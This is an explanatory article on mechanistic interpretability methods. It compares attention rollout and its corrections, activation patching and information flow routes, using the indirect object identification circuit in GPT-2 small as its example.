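# Attention-based circuit discovery compared with attention rollout and activation patching

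## Circuits and the flow of information in a transformer

A circuit is the part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their answers by taking the computation apart. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most later large language models. Even a small transformer has well over a hundred parts that could contribute to any given answer, and several families of methods are meant to find the ones that matter. Some examine attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information from one word to another, during a single ordinary run of the model. Others change the model's internal values (its activations) and observe how the output changes. The two approaches often identify different parts, and understanding why requires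 a fairly exact picture of what a transformer computes.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into positive probabilities that sum to one.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) sets out the view of a transformer's internals that most circuit work now uses. The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each token position then carries a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its own output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

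Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original size. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits.

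Since the stream is a sum, one can split the final vector into what each head and each MLP block added. This helps locate the parts responsible for an output, but the split is easy to over-interpret. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers what happens when someone adds a vector at a middle layer. Every later block then receives a different input, and the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps (which rescale the stream) respond to it non-linearly, so the new final vector is not the old one plus the added vector, nor any simple function of the two. A recording of one run therefore shows what each part contributed on that run, but finding out what would happen without a part generally requires running the model again.

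### What an attention head computes

Leaving out the indices for layer and head, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

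Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, and $x_j$ is the stream at a position it reads from, either $i$ itself or an earlier one. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned query, key, value and output matrices. The head's width, $d_h$, is often 64 or 128 and is much smaller than the stream's width. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax runs over all the available $j$, so one position can gain weight merely because another lost some.

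In this formula, the query-key product, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines where the head attends, and the value-output product, $W_V W_O$, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model once, store all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so one can trace exactly how much each token added. But this does not explain the attention weights themselves, which the query-key side of every head computed in the first run.

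Heads in different layers can also combine when a later head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head attends, while changes to the values affect what information it moves.

### Components, edges and ablation

Here, a component is an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge is a connection through which one component reads the output of an earlier one. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP blocks. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) represents the model as a graph with 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The two extra nodes are the input and the output. There are so many edges because each component can read from every earlier one, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs.

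A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges proposed to produce a given behaviour. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines running a circuit on its own as running the whole model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. These options are not fully interchangeable. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing can disrupt computation unrelated to the behaviour under study. Using an average removes only what varies across the prompts used to compute it, so the choice of prompts affects what the ablation removes.

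### Indirect object identification

The running example is a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does it. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using both orders of the two names in the opening clause.

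Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one (here "Mary" minus "John"). Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the probability of the correct name averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because it scores the next token outright instead of only comparing two names. So the logit difference measures which of the two names the model favors, and largely leaves out what makes the model predict a name at all.

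Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that have the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. Such a prompt is a counterfactual input, one that differs from the original in the feature under study. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would not have removed the information that a name repeats, because a name repeats in every one of them.

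The circuit they found has 26 heads, which in effect find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. The table lists the groups of heads, where "9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Attends from → to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after first "John" → first "John" | records which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
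| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → word after first "John" | gives the same signal by a longer route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | turns name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | raises the score of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
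| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → varies | takes over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first finding the name movers and then, at each step, the earlier heads that the known ones depended on. The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and they seem to copy names. When the researchers passed a name through a name mover's value-output product and then the unembedding matrix, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

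What keeps the name movers on "Mary" is the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which write into their queries. They send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated these by substituting activations from prompts in which one signal was reversed or scrambled, and found that the logit difference came out close to

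$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. Position matters more than twice as much as identity. With both reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16 and the model preferred "John". The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. In this circuit its output works as a pointer to the first "John".

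Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network, is the reason, but they did not establish the cause. They kept eight backup heads whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2%, and they acknowledge that the boundary of this group is somewhat arbitrary. Later work nevertheless often treats the 26 heads as the right answer.

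With the remaining heads ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should make errors more likely. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

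The circuit's largest gap is that it doesn't explain what the MLP blocks do. Removing any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour. The circuit is also specific to GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Mamba model, which has no attention heads, that does IOI by shifting names one position forward with convolutions. It also describes a toy transformer that solves a purely symbolic version of the task with one layer and two heads.

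### Three questions

Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads among the things they did not understand. They had shown that these heads matter and what they do to the name movers, but not why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The methods in this field differ in which of these questions they address.

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token reaches each later position by multiplying attention matrices across layers. Ferrando and colleagues therefore class it with methods that attribute a prediction to the input, rather than with those that rate components. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extends this kind of tracing to components. Its method, IFR, works backwards from the final position and keeps an edge when the vector it carries makes up much of the sum it joins. Both rollout and IFR take the attention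 weights as given.

Attention-causal communication (ACC) analyzes the query-key side of a head to find the earlier components that made it attend where it did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version, ACC++. It splits the stream at each end of an attention link into pieces that earlier components wrote. It then removes the most influential pieces from the attention calculation one by one, without rerunning the model, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. IFR and ACC++ are both forms of attention-based circuit discovery, which builds a graph of components from how attention is computed in one unmodified run.

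Activation patching directly tests which components change the output by replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the effect. Related gradient-based methods estimate the same effect with less computation. The result always depends on the choice of replacement input.

A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. In IOI, the second "John" passes a good deal of information to the final position through the S-inhibition heads, so a method that traces tokens should rate it highly. But that information counts against the answer "John", so it would be a mistake to read the high rating as support for that answer. Similarly, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they lower the score for "Mary".

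Ferrando and Voita compared routes and patching on IOI. Their routes consisted largely of the heads Wang and colleagues found, but also included several that appeared for almost every prompt and were absent from the patching circuit. When they subtracted the routes for prompts with three different names, these extra heads disappeared. The extra heads contribute to the prediction but do nothing specific to choosing between Mary and John. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied both methods to multilingual models, also notes that information flow routes tend to find more generic components and larger circuits.

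*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how models connect words to things in their surroundings, such as objects in an image. It identifies two kinds of attention head using saliency, a score for how strongly information flows along an attention link. Gather heads direct at least 30% of their saliency towards the token for the object, and aggregate heads direct at least 30% from that token to the position just before the matching word. Zeroing the aggregate heads made the model significantly worse at predicting the word than zeroing control heads did, but zeroing the gather heads had no such effect. The gather heads may be irrelevant to the output, or other heads may have compensated for them, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

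## Attention rollout and its corrections

Attention rollout traces attention back to the input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed it because attention weights in late layers are hard to interpret. Each weight links two positions, but by those layers the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens, so a large weight on the fifth position is not the same as a large weight on the fifth word. In the small model they studied, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

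### From attention weights to a token map

Rollout uses the attention weights from one run and has three steps.

1. Average the heads in each layer. If $A^{l,h}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, with one row for each position that reads, then a layer with $H$ heads gets $A^l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{l,h}$.
2. Mix in the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: $\hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}A^l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$.
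3. Multiply the results, with the last layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^1$. Row $i$ of $R$ gives the share of each input token at position $i$.

The identity matrix represents what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. If a layer's attention simply added a weighted average of the vectors $V$ at the positions it attends to, the layer would turn $V$ into $V + AV = (A + I)V$. Each row of $A + I$ sums to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to make its rows proportions again. The one-half comes from assuming that attention adds as much to the stream as the stream already holds, rather than from a measurement.

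A path from a late position to an input token passes through one position in each layer, and its weight is the product of the shares along the way. The multiplication in step 3 sums the weights of all paths between the two, which gives their entry in $R$.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Take three tokens in a GPT-style model, where a causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. Suppose the averaged attention is the same in every layer, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first row has no alternative, since the first token can attend only to itself. Equal mixing with the identity gives

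$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.15 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With two layers, three paths lead from token 3 back to token 1. The path can move to token 1 in the later layer (0.3 × 1), move there in the earlier layer (0.55 × 0.3), or pass through token 2 (0.15 × 0.4). Their weights add up to 0.525. Doing the same for tokens 2 and 3 gives token 3 a rollout of (0.525, 0.1725, 0.3025).

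### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same graph but treats the weights as edge capacities. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the maximum flow from a position in a late layer to a given input token. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge share its capacity.

In the two-layer example, up to 0.3 can flow from token 3 to token 1 directly in the later layer, 0.15 by way of token 2, and 0.3 by staying at token 3 for one layer first, for a total of 0.75. The flows to tokens 2 and 3 are 0.30 and 0.55. The three flows do not sum to one because the algorithm solves a separate problem for each input token.

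Rollout estimates how much of each token's information arrives if information divides exactly in proportion to attention, while flow gives the most that could arrive. In practice, flow tends to spread importance over a group of tokens, and rollout gives sharper maps. Flow also takes much more computation, which according to Abnar and Zuidema grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

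### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods mainly on subject-verb agreement. The model reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb must agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distractor. They trained a transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer and no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other one. It reached 96% accuracy.

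They then used two independent measures of which tokens mattered. The first, blank-out, replaces each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and records the change in the probability of the correct class. The second takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. For each sentence, they ranked the tokens by each score and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They averaged over 2,000 sentences for the agreement model and 100 for DistilBERT, a small pretrained model adapted to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the results at the last layer.

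| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement model, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Agreement model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the agreement task, rollout and flow were clearly better than raw attention from the same layer. Flow's main advantage over rollout was in the middle of the network. At layer 3, it scored 0.70 against blank-out, compared with 0.51 for rollout. But raw attention from the first layer alone scored 0.69 against blank-out, nearly as much as rollout over all six layers. So on this task, rollout mostly recovered information that was already visible in the first layer but obscured in later ones.

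The DistilBERT result is much weaker. All three correlations are close to zero, and they differ by far less than the standard deviation across sentences (about 0.2). Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), also point out that Abnar and Zuidema did not use any benchmark whose correct importance scores come from outside the model.

None of these tests used a decoder, the causally masked type of transformer used in GPT-2 and most current language models. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder both methods would favour early tokens. They suggested first correcting for how many positions each token can attend to, but did not try this correction.

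### Collapse onto the first token

The three-token example shows how serious this bias becomes. The table gives token 3's rollout as the number of layers grows.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.173 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.915 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

At twelve layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, about 99.5% of the rollout is on token 1, whatever the tokens are. A path traced backwards through the layers from token 3 either stays where it is or moves to an earlier token at each layer, because the mask rules out later ones. Once it reaches token 1 it can never leave, since token 1 attends only to itself. Token 3 keeps only 55% of its share at each layer, so after $L$ layers it has $0.55^L$ left. Token 2 gains a little from token 3 but loses 40% of what it holds at each layer,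 so its share also approaches zero as $L$ grows.

This happens even if no head favours the first token. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the product would still converge to the first token, only more slowly. Softmax gives every available token a nonzero weight, so in every layer each position after the first passes some of its weight to earlier ones.

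Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version for networks made only of attention layers, with no residual connections. They assumed that the query and key matrices stay bounded across layers, and so do the products of the value matrices. The cumulative share of token $j$ at any position is then at most

$$C\,(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$$

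after $t$ layers, for every token after the first, where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The share shrinks exponentially with depth, and the bound is tighter for later tokens. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it, because information can still pass from window to window.

Many models also use positional encodings that favour nearby tokens, which have the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues analysed an encoding that lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. Within a single layer, attention falls steadily with distance, but across $t$ layers the cumulative share peaks roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. For $m = 0.5$ and twelve layers, that is about 18 tokens. Doubling the depth doubles this distance, so in a deep enough network the peak still reaches the start of the text.

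In an attention-only network this is a real property of the model. With one head per layer and no residual connections, each output vector is exactly a sum of transformed input vectors weighted by the product of the attention matrices. Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from eight labelled items. They placed the relevant item at random so that the training data had no positional bias. The deeper networks were more accurate when the relevant item came early.

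In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much each position influenced the final prediction in ten pretrained language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They used the size of the gradient with respect to each input token, averaged over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each. Influence did not collapse, and it was often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens having more influence than those in the middle.

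The fixed one-half turned out to be largely responsible for the mismatch. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a weight $\lambda_t$ for each layer $t$, so that the matrix for that layer becomes $(1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^t$. They estimated the weight from the sizes of the vectors in an ordinary run:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^t\| + \|\text{Attn}(X^{t-1})\| - \|X^{t-1}\|}{2\,\|X^t\|}.$$

Here $X^{t-1}$ and $X^t$ are the residual stream before and after the attention update, and $\text{Attn}(X^{t-1})$ is what attention adds. If attention adds little compared with $X^{t-1}$, $\lambda_t$ is small.

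The distance between the predicted and measured profiles is how far one would have to shift the influence along the text, as a fraction of its length, to turn one profile into the other. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance was 0.62 for attention without any residual term, 0.60 for the fixed one-half, and 0.09 for the measured weights. Adding the identity matrix in the original way therefore barely improved on leaving it out.

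The three-token example shows the same effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ instead of 0.5, token 1 has 54% of token 3's rollout after twelve layers rather than 99.5%, but it reaches more than 99.9% after a hundred layers. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that later tokens keep some share if the sum of the weights over all layers stays finite, and that rollout collapses if the sum grows without limit, as it does for any constant weight. The result is about infinitely deep networks, and they do not claim that the weights measured in real models would have a finite sum.

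The comparison concerns average influence by position, so it does not show that rollout with measured weights can explain individual predictions. For the five models whose positional encoding allowed it, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the attention calculation, keeping only the mask and the preference for nearby tokens, and the profiles still matched well. Their version predicts how much a token at position 40 usually matters, but it was never tested on whether "Mary" matters more than "store" in a particular sentence.

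### Attention sinks

Trained models add a second source of first-token weight. Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) credits the term to Xiao and colleagues and says that the first token is by far the most common location for sinks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the beginning of the text.

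The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because it is always present. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that, under a causal mask, every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token receives nothing from the others through attention. Its vector therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the text, which makes it a stable target.

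Wu and colleagues connect sinks with their theorem, which predicts that cumulative attention will gather on tokens that every position can reach directly or indirectly. Earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues had found sinks in the same places. When each position could see only a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text instead of moving to the first token of each window. When the opening tokens could all attend to one another, sinks formed on all of them. Replacing softmax with a function that can output exact zeros made sinks weaker. This agreement is suggestive, but a sink is a concentration of attention within one head, whereas collapse comes from multiplying layers and would happen without any sinks.

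Sinks are a problem for rollout because a head can attend to the first token without moving much information from it. If an inactive head places 60% of its attention there, rollout still counts that 60% as information received. Researchers do not fully agree on how inactive these heads are. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes work that treats sinks as a way of doing nothing, as well as a recent analysis which argues that the first token carries structured information about the whole input. Attention weights alone cannot settle this, because they show where a head attends but not what it copies.

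### What rollout leaves out

Rollout's most obvious omission is the value vectors. A head adds $a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$ from each position $j$, but rollout keeps only $a_{ij}$, so it can overcount attention sinks.

Rollout also omits the MLP blocks because it uses only the attention matrices. These blocks can strengthen, change or cancel what attention has moved, and GPT-2 small needs them for IOI.

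Averaging the heads also counts a head that writes a large vector the same as one that writes almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema averaged them for simplicity, but say that one can also apply their methods to each head separately. Even then, attention weights could not separate the name movers in GPT-2 small from the negative name movers, because the weights are never negative.

The agreement experiment shows the same problem. In a correctly classified sentence with the subject "article" and the distractor "systems", rollout and flow both gave high weight to both nouns. In a misclassified sentence, both methods gave high weight to a plural noun that was not the subject, and Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this can explain the error. But the distractor also had a high weight in the sentence the model got right. The map shows that information from a noun may have reached the output, but not whether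 it pushed the model towards singular or plural.

Finally, the rollout calculation does not depend on which output token is being explained, so it gives the same map whether we ask why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" or why it does not predict "John".

### Norm-weighted attention

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, address the missing value vectors. They replace the attention weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

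$$\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)W_O,$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant. Suppose that in the three-token example token 1 is a sink, with a transformed vector of length 0.1, while tokens 2 and 3 have vectors of length 1. Token 3's attention weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted lengths are 0.06, 0.3 and 0.1, so token 2 is now the largest contributor and token 1 the smallest.

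Something close to this happens in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT places a separator token at the end of each segment, and many heads give that token a great deal of attention. Earlier researchers had found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. This may be because the separator's transformed vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention (a correlation of −0.69), so the large weight and the short vector largely cancelled. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06).

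They then tested whether the norms identify the right tokens, using a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they took the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest norm and compared the pairing with one made by people. In the best layer, which was the same for both methods, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The improvement from using norms is moderate, but this test at least used correct answers that did not come from the model.

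The same formula can handle several heads at once by adding their vectors before measuring the length, $\|\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\|$. Heads that write opposite vectors then cancel, which is impossible when averaging attention weights. But the formula covers only what attention adds, so it leaves out the residual connection and the MLP, and it can't follow a token across layers.

### ALTI

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) goes further by including the residual stream. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, build on a 2021 extension of the norm method, which splits the output $y_i$ of a whole attention block into one vector for each input position plus a constant. The vector from position $j$ is

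$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O + \mathbb{1}[i=j]\,x_i\Big)\mathbf{L}.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[i=j]\,x_i$ is the residual stream, which contributes only to its own position. The matrix $\mathbf{L}$ and the number $\sigma_i$ come from layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Once $\sigma_i$ is fixed at its value from the run, everything else is linear and the split is exact. The residual term enters at its true size, so there is no need to assume a weight of one-half. In the 2021 work, attention had a fairly small effect in BERT compared with the residual stream, which also suggests that equal mixing overstates attention.

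Ferrando and colleagues then changed how one measures a contribution. A vector can be long and still point away from the sum it joins. They therefore use its distance from the output,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose two positions contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 1), so the output is (3, 1). By length, the second vector is about a quarter of the total. ALTI gives it zero, because it is as far from the output as the output is from the origin. Adding absolute values also makes the score less sensitive to the few dimensions in which transformer vectors have extremely large entries, since ordinary length squares each entry.

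The last step is the same as in rollout. ALTI puts the contributions into a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices.

Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest. Removing ALTI's choices affected the prediction more than removing those of rollout or any gradient method they tried. They also tested consistency across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. These models make nearly the same predictions, so a method should rank nearly the same tokens highest in each. ALTI's rankings were more consistent than those of the gradient methods. This test can't show that the rankings are right, because a method that always chose the first word would be perfectly consistent.

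ALTI still leaves out the MLP blocks. It also leaves out the step that turns the last layer's vectors into an answer, so it cannot give a separate explanation for each possible answer, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. It usually assigns a contribution that opposes the output a score of zero instead of a negative one.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues bring in the MLP blocks by running part of the model again. Their method, value zeroing, appears in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). To find out how much position $i$ relies on position $j$ in a given layer, they set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head, recompute the layer's output at $i$, and measure how far its direction has changed:

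$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output of the layer, including its MLP block, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector of $j$. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same. Deleting the token instead would make every head redistribute its attention, so the measurement would mix the loss of the token's content with the effects of attending elsewhere.

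The main test used sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", for example, only "museums" makes "these" correct instead of "this". A good method should show that the blank relies on that word. Mohebbi and colleagues collected 4,276 such sentences, used half of them for testing, and ran BERT, which chose correctly 96% of the time. In every layer, value zeroing scored the deciding word higher than the other methods for measuring token mixing did. Raw attention did worse than random scores.

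Taking the lengths of the value vectors into account improved considerably on raw attention. Also including the residual stream and layer normalisation, but not the MLP block, made the deciding word seem to matter very little. When the MLP block was included too, the word mattered again. Including more of the layer therefore does not always improve the explanation, and leaving out the MLP block can make it look as if the model ignores a word that it needs.

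They also found that the scores were higher in layers where a separate classifier could more easily extract the relevant information from the model's vectors. This evidence does not depend on anyone's idea of which word should matter.

Value zeroing is a local form of ablation, so it no longer relies on one unmodified run. It measures the effect on the output of the same layer, not on the model's answer. A vector can change direction considerably without changing the logits that matter, and the score is the same whether the change helps or harms the correct answer. Following tokens through the whole model still requires multiplying the layers' score matrices together, as in rollout.

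### Gradient-weighted relevance

The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf is the only one of the four corrections that starts from a particular answer. It first uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which begins with the score for the chosen answer and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs according to how much they contributed. This gives a relevance $R^{l,h}$ for every attention weight in head $h$ of layer $l$. The method then multiplies each relevance by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the same attention weight, written $\nabla A^{l,h}$:

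$$\bar{A}^l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot R^{l,h}\big)^{+}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means replacing negative results with zero. The matrices $\bar{A}^l$ replace $\hat{A}^l$ in rollout, and their product across layers is the final map.

This method corrects two of rollout's omissions. Its map depends on the answer, because both the relevance and the gradient do. It also no longer counts the heads equally, since an attention weight that does not affect the answer has a gradient near zero. The backward pass goes through the MLP blocks and the value vectors too. But the method sets negative results to zero, which removes evidence against the answer. In IOI, a map for "Mary" would probably leave out much of what the negative name movers do, although a full account of the prediction would include this as evidence against "Mary".

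The method comes from work on images. If a picture contains two objects, rollout gives the same map for both. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, reproduce examples in which rollout highlights both objects and much of the background, while gradient-weighted relevance isolates the object that the chosen label refers to. These examples are illustrations, not measurements. The original rollout method includes residual (skip) connections through the identity matrix, and its fault is that it gives them a fixed weight. Mondal and Jagtap are therefore inaccurate in attributing rollout's noisy maps partly to its ignoring these connections. Chefer, Gur and Wolf did not compare their method with attention flow, which they found too slow to run.

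### A map of tokens is not a circuit

All these corrections change the numbers in the matrices, but the result is still a table with one row and one column for each token. On an IOI prompt, even a perfect table could show only that the second "John" strongly affects the final position, not that the information travels through the S-inhibition heads, because the calculation combines all the heads in each layer. The table contains no components or edges between them, so it cannot be a circuit or be tested as one by ablating everything outside it. Finding a circuit requires keeping the heads and MLP blocks separate, as information flow routes do by applying an ALTI-style measure to each component's vector.

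## Finding circuits from attention in a single run

Ferrando and Voita draw one run of the model as a graph that keeps the components separate. Every token position has two nodes in each layer, one for the residual stream after the attention block and one for after the MLP block. Each node is a sum of vectors, each of which is an incoming edge. A node after an MLP block has two incoming edges, the stream from before the block and the vector the block adds. A node after an attention block has many more, because each head adds a separate vector from each position it can attend to. At the fifteenth token of a prompt, each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer can attend to 15 positions, so the node has 181 incoming edges, including the existing stream.

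These edges connect states of the residual stream, so a head or MLP block is a label on an edge rather than a node. Ferrando and Voita count a head as part of the routes if at least one of its edges is selected.

### Information flow routes

The edge score applies ALTI's measure to every vector added into a node. A vector's proximity is the length of the node's sum minus the distance from the sum to the vector, or zero if that is negative. Both the length and the distance again use the sum of absolute values. The vector's score is its share of the total proximity, so the scores of all the edges into a node add up to one. The search then works backwards from the output.

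1. Start from the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer.
2. Score every edge into this node and keep those above a threshold $\tau$.
3. Go to the nodes at the other end of the kept edges and repeat, until only the token embeddings are left.

Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 to draw the routes for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and 0.03 to count how often each head appeared over many prompts. For Llama 2-7B, they used 0.01. MLP blocks usually score higher than heads, partly because the method splits the attention block into many small vectors but leaves the MLP block whole. Ferrando and Voita suggest separate thresholds for heads and MLP blocks but did not try them.

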